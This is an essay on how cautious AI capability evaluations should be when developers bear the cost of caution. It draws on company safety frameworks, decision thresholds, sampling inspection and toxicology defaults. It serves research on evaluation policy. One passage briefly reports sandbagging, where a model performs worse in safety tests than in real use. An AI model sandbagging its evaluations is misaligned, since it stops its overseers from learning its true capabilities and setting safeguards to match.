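# Conservative assumptions in evaluating AI capabilities when developers bear the cost of caution

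## The decision and its two possible errors

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and sometimes during training. These tests and studies, called capability evaluations, might measure whether a model can find security holes in software or how much it helps a beginner with laboratory work on a pathogen. If the abilities look dangerous, the company adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter and monitor its use, restrict access, protect it against theft, or withhold it.

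Test results seldom settle whether a model is dangerous. Testers try a sample of tasks under controlled conditions, but the danger depends on what other people could do with the model given more time and different tools. The developer or a regulator often has to decide on safeguards before anyone can resolve that uncertainty. Either could mistakenly treat a dangerous model as safe or a safe model as dangerous. Toxicologists and nuclear engineers have long chosen assumptions that make the first error rarer and the second more common. People disagree about whether AI evaluations should do the same, partly because the developer seems to bear the burden of the extra caution.

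### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one version of the procedure. OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026, but the 2025 text shows the steps clearly. Its reports on capabilities and safeguards follow a pattern that Anthropic also used.

1. OpenAI writes a threat model, which is an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
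2. From the threat model it derives capability thresholds: levels of ability, which it fixes in advance, at which it requires stronger safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the lower level, "High", when it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with the tools that such people had in 2021.
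3. Testers run automated tests. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available, because an attacker would also try to get the most out of it. This effort is known as elicitation. Each test has a score, again set beforehand, which indicates that the model may have reached the threshold.
4. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not. It can also ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts.
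5. A model at the High level needs effective safeguards before release, and protection against theft while OpenAI is still developing it. At the upper level, "Critical", it needs safeguards against severe harm during development too. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership takes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

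The threshold describes what people could accomplish with the model, but testers can't ask a novice to build a real weapon. They use stand-ins instead, such as questions about how to fix a failed laboratory step, and somebody then has to judge what the score implies. OpenAI leaves this to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk analysis from risk evaluation, terms that risk managers in other industries also use. Analysis means gathering information on how likely and how serious a harm is, and evaluation means deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An assessor can add caution during the analysis by assuming that attackers are skilled, and a decision-maker can add it during the evaluation by accepting little risk.

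The decision also comes up more than once in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has separate measures for research, use by company staff, and public release.

### Company safety frameworks

Such a procedure is based on a company safety framework, in which the developer states which dangerous capabilities it will look for, what level of each would call for stronger safeguards, what those safeguards are, and who decides.

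Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that version paired each capability level with required protections. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time.

The promise has since weakened. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has a table of capability thresholds, but it now lists two sets of safeguards beside them: those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the second set if others don't, because a careful company that stops while others carry on may leave the world less safe, with the least careful developers setting the pace.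 So even a developer that agrees about the right level of caution may decline to adopt it by itself.

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and a developer that writes its own framework can also leave it vague. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that grades AI companies on safety, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Without a numerical threshold, the developer chooses how much caution to apply at the time of the decision, when a delay is most expensive for it.

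According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act drew on these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Four outcomes

For simplicity, suppose that a model is either dangerous or not, where "dangerous" means that it could contribute to severe harm unless the developer strengthens its safeguards. The developer either strengthens them or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

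| | Developer strengthens the safeguards | Developer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is dangerous** | Justified caution. The developer pays for safeguards that the public needs. | Missed hazard. The public seems to bear the loss: deaths, injuries, damage. |
| **The model is not dangerous** | False alarm. The developer seems to bear the loss: delay, lost sales, the cost of the safeguards. | Justified release. Neither side loses. |

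Statisticians call a missed hazard a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. Both are errors about the model, and neither necessarily leads to harm. If a developer releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards and nobody happens to misuse it, the developer has still missed the hazard.

Safeguards, by contrast, use resources from the start, whether or not the alarm was true. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening its controls at the time because it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, but the monitoring would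 have used just as much computing power on a harmless model.

The table's division of losses is only approximate. The abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it useful. OpenAI notes that biological skill can lead to cures and that hacking skill can protect vulnerable systems. A false alarm therefore also harms users who have to wait for such a model or get a restricted version. A developer whose model contributes to a disaster may also lose its customers and face claims for damages.

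### What makes an assumption conservative

A conservative assumption is one that an assessor chooses because it is more likely to overestimate a hazard than underestimate it. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British nuclear industry guide from the Safety Directors Forum, gives the example of an assessor who assumes that an accident would expose a worker to a radiation dose of 60 millisieverts when the best estimate is 15.

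People easily confuse conservative assumptions with other ways of handling uncertainty, and an invented case helps show the difference. A developer believes that a model becomes dangerous once an attacker can get it to complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks. In the developer's test, the model completes 40. Attackers may have better tools, so five testers each guess how many tasks a capable attacker would get the model to complete. Their guesses are 42, 42, 43, 45 and 63.

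- A best estimate leans neither way. The Safety Directors Forum points out that the phrase is ambiguous, since it can refer to the mean, the median or the most common value. For the five guesses these are 47, 43 and 42. The guide prefers the mean, which takes account of the one tester who is much more worried than the rest.
- With a conservative assumption the developer might plan on 55. That is above four of the five guesses, so it is more likely to be too high than too low, but it is not the highest figure anyone has in mind.
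- The worst case is the level that no credible case exceeds. For an attacker with almost unlimited time and money it might be 80. An assessor can adopt the worst case as the conservative value, though the nuclear guide warns that this may be too much.
- A safety margin is a distance that the developer deliberately keeps between the measured level and the level it thinks dangerous. It could demand stronger safeguards for any model that completes more than 35 tasks in its own test, which leaves a margin of 25. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, which the company has since replaced, had a margin without a number: Anthropic could release a model under its existing standard if the capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.
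- A strict decision rule leaves the estimate alone and sets a high bar for acting on it. The developer could require stronger safeguards unless the chance of reaching 60 is below 5%. If each tester's guess counts equally, that chance is one in five, and the rule demands safeguards although the best estimate is well under 60.

In this example, the conservative assumption doesn't change the decision. It puts the model at 55, which is still below the threshold, so the developer would release it without stronger safeguards, as it would on the best estimate. The worst case, the margin and the strict rule would each prevent that release. We therefore learn little about how cautious a decision was from knowing that the assessment behind it used conservative assumptions.

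The word "conservative" is also ambiguous. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), an opinion from the scientific committee of the European Food Safety Authority, distinguishes how likely the truth is to be less harmful than the estimate from how much less harmful it could be. Two estimates may each have a 95% chance of erring on the safe side, while one overstates the harm by a tenth and the other overstates it tenfold. A decision-maker who knows only the probability cannot tell whether the precaution is modest or excessive.

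The committee applies the same thinking to yes-or-no questions, and whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is one such question. Answering conservatively means putting the case in the more harmful category without being sure it belongs there. Assessors can estimate the probability that it does, but how high that probability must be to justify the label is a value judgement, which the committee wants the decision-maker to make openly. An assessor who simply calls the result conservative has made that judgement for the decision-maker without showing what it was.

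### Two opposite uses of the word

Safety engineers and toxicologists call an assessment "conservative" if it leans towards overstating the hazard. OpenAI uses the word the same way when it discusses sandbagging, a model's tendency to perform worse in a safety test than in real use. If testers cannot overcome sandbagging, OpenAI proposes that they use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model can do, a figure that is probably too high.

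Some writing about AI evaluation uses "conservative" in the opposite sense. A test that elicits dangerous behaviour from a model proves it can do at least that much, but the test may miss something worse. An estimate based on such a test is a modest claim, and scientists often call modest claims conservative. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, uses the word this way for AI risk evaluations that underestimate the worst a model could do.

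The two camps agree about the tests. OpenAI also regards the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But a reader who takes "conservative" in the engineers' sense will conclude from the Singapore document that current tests err on the side of safety, when its point is that they err on the side of danger. The nuclear guide has a better word for an assumption that errs towards danger, "optimism". The engineers' usage is less confusing for decisions about safeguards, and in that usage a conservative assessment always errs towards overestimating the hazard.

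A developer could simply compare its best estimate with the threshold and act on the result, which would at least be simple and open to checking. Anyone who asks for more caution has to explain why a deliberately biased estimate should lead to better decisions than an honest one. They also have to say where to add the bias (in the assumptions, in a margin or in the decision rule) and how large it should be, since a large enough bias would flag every model. The developer bears the cost of caution, but it chose to build the model and hopes to profit from it, while the people whom a missed hazard would hurt mostly had no say. Does that difference justify more caution than the sizes of the two losses alone would?

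## Weighing a missed hazard against a false alarm

If a false alarm would do little harm and a missed hazard a great deal, it makes sense to add safeguards well before anyone is sure that a model is dangerous, whoever bears the losses. Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about whether the harm a mistake would do should affect how much evidence we require. Medical researchers later worked out a formula relating the two.

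### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned in these steps ("qua" means "in the role of"):

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
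2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements in their role as scientists, and not only as private citizens.

Rudner argued that we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient. We would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a faulty buckle does little harm. Rudner saw the same choice in statistics, where researchers have to pick a significance level. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts that she will report an effect about one time in twenty when there is no real effect.

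The claim that a model has not crossed the threshold is a hypothesis of the same kind. No set of tests proves it, so somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. If Rudner was right, that decision should depend on what would happen if the model had crossed the threshold.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are rather than accept or reject them. Suppose that inspectors sample a batch of polio vaccine and find no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer that the whole batch is safe than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. A scientist who accepts the batch as safe has to use one standard of evidence for both, and a standard strict enough for the doctor is too strict for the vet. If she gives them a probability instead, each can weigh it against their own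 stakes. An AI tester who took this advice might report a 3% chance that a model is dangerous and let the decision-maker choose how to act on it, much as the European Food Safety Authority's scientific committee recommends.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, which also requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. The exchange matters less in practice than it seems to, because a tester can report 3% and add that the figure is uncertain.

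Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gave the more practical answer that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 a contractor for the paper industry brought together seven pathologists, who could not agree on how to classify the slides and decided by majority vote.

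A pathologist who classifies every borderline case as harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which could lead to weak regulation, while classifying them all as cancer could lead to needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because the rats on the two higher doses had visibly poisoned livers. Any probability a regulator later calculated from the counts would depend on these judgements without showing them.

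Testers of AI models face borderline cases too. A model may complete most of a hacking task but fail at the last step, or succeed only after a hint. Someone has to score that run before anyone can estimate how dangerous the model is.

*The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele 2012) also defends Rudner's conclusion, arguing that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgements. Testers can still follow Jeffrey's advice and report a probability if they also explain how they settled the doubtful cases.

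Douglas accepted that scientists can ignore the consequences of error when they are almost certain to be right, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside their field, but neither exception applies to tests for dangerous capabilities.

### A rule for deciding

Someone has to decide whether a probability is high enough to act on. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer proposed a rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning, which also applies to AI models.

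Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Each of the four possible outcomes has a cost, counting everyone it affects:

| | Developer strengthens the safeguards | Developer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is dangerous** | *A* | *B* |
| **The model is not dangerous** | *C* | *D* |

The expected cost of a decision is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For strengthening the safeguards it is *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*, and for leaving them alone it is *pB* + (1 − *p*)*D*. Strengthening them is cheaper when

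*p*(*B* − *A*) > (1 − *p*)(*C* − *D*).

Both brackets of costs have a plain meaning. *B* − *A* is the net loss from failing to safeguard a dangerous model; call it *M*, for missed hazard. *C* − *D* is the net loss from safeguarding a harmless one; call it *F*, for false alarm. The condition becomes *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

***p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).**

If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should act when danger is more likely than not. If a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of danger is above 10%. Doctors often reason like this without doing the calculation. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, they may treat a patient for malaria when malaria is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they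 start chemotherapy.

In an invented case, stronger safeguards for a model would cost $200 million, including what users lose by waiting, whether or not the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, they would prevent an expected $10.2 billion of harm. *F* is $200 million, and *M* is $10 billion rather than $10.2 billion because a developer that leaves a dangerous model alone saves the price of the safeguards. The threshold is 0.2/10.2, or about 2%, so the developer should strengthen the safeguards even if the model is 97% likely to be harmless.

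The caution in this calculation comes entirely from the difference between the two losses, so every number could be a best estimate and nobody has to exaggerate the hazard.

The expected harm from missing a dangerous model can be about ten billion dollars even when a catastrophe would do far more damage, because a dangerous model does not always lead to a disaster. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, as did the definition of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's 2023 policy. If a dangerous model without stronger safeguards had a one-in-fifty chance of contributing to $510 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $10.2 billion.

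*p* must then exclude the one-in-fifty chance. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn doctors in *The threshold model revisited* about this kind of double counting, in which the same bad outcome helps define both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving it untreated. An AI developer that used the chance of a disaster as *p* and also discounted *M* for the same chance would make its model look far safer than it is.

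### Why passing a test may not be enough

The developer now tests the model. A model passes if the test does not flag it, which usually means it did badly at the dangerous tasks. Suppose that before the test the developer puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 5%, perhaps based on how similar models turned out, and that the test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 harmless.

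| | Test catches half of dangerous models | Test catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model which passes is dangerous | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| What to do after a pass, with a 2% threshold | Strengthen the safeguards | Leave them alone |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 21% | 30% |

A pass on the weaker test lowers the probability from 5% to 2.8%, which is still high enough that the developer should strengthen the safeguards. The developer should also strengthen them if the model fails, so the test result doesn't affect this decision.

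The bottom row shows that most alarms would be false with either test. With the weaker test, false alarms outnumber true ones by almost four to one. It is still right to act on every alarm given these losses, though a developer could easily take so many false alarms as evidence of excessive caution.

### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Manufacturers faced the same two errors a century ago. A buyer who receives thousands of parts cannot check each one, so an inspector takes a sample and rejects the whole lot if the sample has too many defects. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to protect the buyer at the lowest inspection cost. ASQ, an association for quality professionals, credits Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories with two concepts that statisticians still use. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a good lot,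 and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a bad one.

In the example above, the producer's risk is 10%, the share of harmless models that the test flags. The consumer's risk is 50% for the weaker test and 20% for the better one. These figures alone don't give the probability that a particular model is dangerous, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

An inspector can lower one risk by moving the cut-off, but only by raising the other. Suppose that 1% of the parts in a good lot are defective and 10% in a bad one. The risks for three possible inspection plans are:

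| Parts in the sample | Accept the lot if the sample has | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | no defects | 18% | 12% |
| 20 | at most 1 defect | 2% | 39% |
| 50 | at most 2 defects | 1% | 11% |

With 20 parts, allowing one defect almost removes the producer's risk but more than triples the consumer's. Both risks are lower with the sample of 50 than with either smaller plan, but the inspector has to check more than twice as many parts.

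Douglas makes the same point about animal studies. Changing the significance level only trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse. To reduce both, researchers need a better experiment, such as one with more animals. Better experiments are expensive. A two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Engineers use graphs called operating characteristic (OC) curves to show how likely a test plan is to accept a batch at each level of defects. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* recommends these curves to test planners because they show how much more testing a stricter standard would take.

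Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, called the common practice of fixing both risks in advance at customary levels unacceptable unless the levels depend on the size of the lot and the other features of the problem. For AI models, the size of the losses matters most. The better test above catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. For a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, the expected loss from missed hazards is 5% × 20% × $10 billion, or $100 million. The expected loss from false alarms is 95% × 10% × $200 million, or $19 million, which brings the total to $119 million.

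Now suppose that the developer lowers the score at which it raises the alarm, so that the test catches 92% of dangerous models and flags 30% of harmless ones, three times the previous rate. Missed hazards then cost $40 million and false alarms $57 million, a total of $97 million, so the test is more useful than before despite the extra false alarms.

### When more testing is worth its price

Since better tests reduce both errors, a developer may want to wait for more evidence before it decides. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful to doctors only if its result is likely to influence what they do. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) turned this idea into two further thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the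 lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it lies between them.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the two thresholds depend on the test's accuracy as well as the costs of treating and not treating. In the invented AI case, if testing were free, the weaker test could change the decision only for models with a prior probability of danger between about 0.4% and 3.5%. The better test could change it between about 0.25% and 8.3%, so only the better test could change the decision for a model at 5%. Both ranges shrink if testing costs money.

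Under the same assumptions, a developer without the better test would strengthen the safeguards on a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, and its expected loss from a false alarm would be 95% × $200 million, or $190 million. The test lowers the expected loss to $119 million, so it is worth running if it costs less than $71 million, including the cost of delay. If the test costs $20 million to run and each month of waiting costs $30 million, it is worth running for one month but not for two. A perfect test would be worth at most $190 million.

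This assumes that nobody can misuse the model while the developer runs more tests. If the model is already on sale, each extra week of testing exposes the public to risk, and the developer must either count that risk as a downside of further testing or restrict the model until testing ends.

Developers can save money by starting with cheap tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests this approach for European regulators. By law, they may not demand evaluations whose burden is clearly out of proportion to their benefit. One of the paper's examples, HonestCyberEval, shows the model which section of code contains a planted flaw, which real attackers would have to find themselves. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but success is only a weak sign of danger. If the result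 is worrying or unclear, the regulator can ask for a more realistic and expensive test, such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

An easy test like this can be valuable even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of dangerous models but also flags half of the harmless ones. If a model has a 5% prior probability of being dangerous, passing the test lowers that to about 0.5%, so the developer needs the expensive test only for models that the easy one flagged.

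### Limits of the rule

The calculation so far assumes that the safeguards work perfectly and that the developer strengthens them either fully or not at all. Real safeguards stop only part of the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this in medicine by dividing the harm of a treatment by the harm it can be expected to prevent. If the $200 million safeguards prevented only half of the $10.2 billion of harm, the threshold would rise from 2% to about 4%. If they prevented a tenth, it would be about 20%. A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous would then fall below the threshold, so these particular safeguards wouldn't be worth their cost. The model could still be unsafe to release, and the developer should see whether stronger safeguards, or withholding the model, would be better value.

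The developer may also have an intermediate option. Suppose that a lighter set of safeguards costs $50 million and prevents 60% of the harm, while the full set still costs $200 million and prevents all of it. The lighter set is worth buying once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.8%. The full set costs another $150 million to prevent the remaining 40%, which is worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeds about 3.7%. The developer should therefore choose the lighter set for a model that has passed either the weaker test, which leaves a 2.8% chance of danger, or the better one, which leaves 1.2%. Without that option, it would have bought the full set after the weaker test and no safeguards after the better one.

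The rule also needs a figure for *M*, and there may be no good one. The figure should cover deaths as well as money, and some people think that losses to the public should count for more than equal losses to a developer. If *M* has no upper limit, the threshold falls to zero, and the developer has to safeguard every model that has any chance of being dangerous, whatever its test results.

A large but finite *M* causes similar trouble. If a dangerous model were certain to cause a net loss of $500 billion, the threshold would be 0.04%. If the initial chance of danger were 5% and the test still wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, it would have to catch more than 99.3% of dangerous ones for a pass to bring the chance of danger below the threshold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests at the time could not rule out a given harmful capability.

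When nobody can put a number on the losses, it helps to work backwards from the probability, *p*, as Nixon and colleagues do. They ask how many times worse a missed hazard would have to be than a false alarm to justify acting, and the answer is (1 − *p*)/*p*. In their example, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Failing to treat her would have to be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly to justify antibiotics. They judge that it isn't, and advise waiting. For the AI model, the ratio is about 34 after it passes the weaker test and about 86 after the better one. People who can't agree on a value for *M* might still agree that a missed hazard is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, which would justify acting in both cases.

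A harder problem is that the probabilities may be little more than guesses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured expert opinion, but the experts themselves may be far off. How often a test catches dangerous models is also uncertain, because nobody has hundreds of models known to be dangerous to try it on.

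A small change in the prior can reverse the decision. If the prior probability of danger is 5%, a pass on the better test lowers it to 1.2%, and the developer can leave the safeguards alone. If the prior is 10%, a pass lowers it only to 2.4%, and the developer should strengthen them. Few people could justify choosing one of these priors over the other. Some decision theorists would ignore probabilities and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Jeffrey thought this too cautious as a general policy but perhaps right for some decisions. A developer that uses probabilities can at least repeat the calculation for every prior it finds believable. If the decision is the same for all of them, the choice of prior doesn't matter, but if it changes, the developer has not shown that the model is safe enough to leave the safeguards as they are.

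## How toxicology builds caution into its defaults

Toxicologists set limits for thousands of chemicals, usually without a good estimate of how likely each one is to harm people at the doses they receive. They fill the gaps with defaults, assumptions they use unless evidence of a stated quality justifies replacing them. Most defaults tend to overestimate the hazard. Many are numbers, so outsiders can see how large the safety margin is and argue about it.

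### From an animal study to a human dose

Suppose a company wants to sell a new food preservative. Toxicologists feed it to groups of rats at different daily doses for two years and leave one group untreated. Rats given 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day develop liver damage, while those given 10 look like the untreated rats. The assessors then work out a permitted dose for people.

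1. They take the highest dose at which they saw no harm, here 10 mg/kg a day. Toxicologists call it the no-observed-adverse-effect level.
2. They divide it by 10, because humans may be more sensitive than rats.
3. They divide by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is 0.1 mg/kg a day, or 7 mg for an adult who weighs 70 kg.
4. If an important study is missing, they divide by up to 10 once more. If nobody has tested the preservative on pregnant animals, for instance, the permitted dose might fall to 0.01 mg/kg, or 0.7 mg a day for the same adult.

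The divisors are called uncertainty factors. Assessors may add others, for example if the study lasted only a few months or if even the lowest dose tested did harm. Since 2002, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has advised against a combined factor above 3,000, on the grounds that data requiring a larger factor are too weak to support any figure.

In the fourth step, the permitted dose falls tenfold even though there is no new evidence that the preservative is harmful. The company can reverse this reduction by running the missing study, if the result is reassuring. The factor therefore protects the public and gives the company a reason to test.

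The first step, finding a dose with no observed harm, is less cautious because small studies can miss harm. If a dose harms 10% of rats and researchers give it to only ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none will show harm. With 50 rats, the chance is about 0.5%. Small studies therefore tend to produce higher "no-effect" doses, and a company that tests less may get a more generous limit.

To fix this, the statistician Kenny Crump proposed the benchmark dose in 1984. Assessors fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups and use it to estimate the dose that would harm a chosen extra share of the animals, often 10%. They start from the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose. A smaller study gives a wider interval with a lower bottom end, so less testing now leads to a stricter limit. The EPA and the European Food Safety Authority prefer this method where the data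 allow it, though they still divide the result by uncertainty factors.

### Where the factor of 100 came from

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, set out the case for dividing by 100 in a three-page 1954 article. They thought people might be more sensitive than laboratory animals and might vary in their sensitivity. They also worried that additives in the same diet might act together. They had few data, and described the number as a good target, not an absolute measure of safety.

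Other toxicologists later explained the 100 as 10 for species times 10 for human variation. In 1993 the British toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each ten again, and the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted a modified version the next year:

| | How the body absorbs, breaks down and removes the chemical | How strongly the tissues react to it | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
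| From rats to humans | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| From an average person to a sensitive one | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |

Because the safety factor has four parts, an assessor can replace one and keep the rest. If measurements show that humans clear a chemical from the body as fast as rats do, the part for that difference falls from 4 to 1 and the total falls from 100 to 25.

Part of the 100-fold factor only corrects for a difference that toxicologists expect. Larger animals have slower metabolisms, and as a rough rule the dose per kilogram that has a given effect falls with the fourth root of body weight. A 70 kg person weighs 280 times as much as a 250 g rat, and the fourth root of 280 is about 4, so the first factor of ten leaves a factor of 2.5 for unexpected differences between the species. A person weighs some 2,300 times as much as a 30 g mouse, so the expected correction is about 7, which leaves only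 1.4.

Dorne, Walton and Renwick reviewed the second factor of ten in 2005, using studies of how quickly people clear drugs. The factor of 3.2 covered nearly all healthy adults for most of the routes by which the body breaks down chemicals, but it did not cover some newborns or people who inherit an inactive form of certain liver enzymes. Lehman and Fitzhugh had wanted the hundredfold factor to cover mixtures, but Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp argued in 2013 that it has no extra margin for them and was never meant as a worst case. They added that anyone who calls the factor too high or too low must first state what share of the population it should protect.

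The factor is therefore conservative for an average adult and a typical chemical, but it may not be for a newborn exposed to a chemical that researchers tested only in mice.

In 1993, a National Academy of Sciences committee reported that young children eat more food for their weight than adults and may react differently to pesticides. In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress told EPA to apply an extra tenfold factor for infants and children when it sets limits for pesticides in food. EPA may use a different factor only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children. For a pesticide with the same study results as the preservative, the extra factor would lower the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 mg/kg. EPA treats this factor as overlapping with the one for missing data, so it does not divide the limit twice for the same missing study.

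EPA has often decided that its data were good enough to reduce or drop the children's factor. The law's protection therefore depends heavily on how readily EPA accepts evidence as reliable.

### The straight line for cancer

Uncertainty factors make sense if there is a dose below which the body copes without harm. Regulators doubted that this was true of cancer, because a single damaged cell might grow into a tumour. If so, dividing the dose by 100 would reduce the risk by an unknown amount without removing it. Regulators instead drew a straight line for the extra risk, from the doses at which they could see cancers down to zero. Under this linear no-threshold assumption, any dose carries some extra risk, and halving the dose halves it.

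Other curves fit the same data. Imagine a chemical that gives 10% of animals cancer at a dose of 100 units. At a dose of 1 unit, the extra risk would be:

| Shape of the curve | Extra risk at 1 unit |
|---|---|
| Rises with the square root of the dose | 1 in 100 |
| Straight line | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rises with the square of the dose | 1 in 100,000 |
| No effect below 5 units | None |

Researchers can't tell these curves apart with an ordinary experiment. Among 50 animals given 1 unit, they would expect 0.5 tumours on the first curve and 0.05 on the straight line. In the 1970s, US government scientists gave a known carcinogen to about 24,000 mice in the hope of measuring a 1% risk. Even with that many mice, they found that the shape of the curve depended on the organ. Liver tumours rose roughly in line with the dose, while bladder tumours stayed rare until the dose was quite high.

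The choice of the straight line was partly political. Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001), in *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions*, trace EPA's cancer defaults to the early 1970s, when President Nixon had declared war on cancer and scientists understood little about its causes. EPA acknowledged in its 1986 guidelines that its linear method gave an upper limit on the risk, and that the true risk "may be as low as zero".

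The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the same choice for radiation. In 1991 it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, or whether the risk is proportional to the dose if they do. It adopted the straight line "as a policy matter" because it had no convincing evidence of a safe threshold. The line had some support at higher doses, since cancers among atomic bomb survivors rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 millisieverts. A straight line is also convenient because regulators can add up doses from different years and sources and calculate the risk from the total.

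Regulators chose a curve that had a plausible biological explanation and that they thought was more likely to overstate the risk than understate it, although the table includes a more cautious one. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, the independent body whose advice most countries follow, called the chosen curve "deliberately cautious" and warned that the actual risk at low doses might be lower.

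### The dispute over low doses of radiation

The argument about the line has lasted for decades because the effect, if there is one, is so small that it is hard to detect when about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, followed 167,003 British radiation workers for an average of 32 years. They estimated that each sievert (1,000 mSv) raises the rate of death from cancers other than leukaemia by 28%, with a 90% confidence interval from 6% to 53%.

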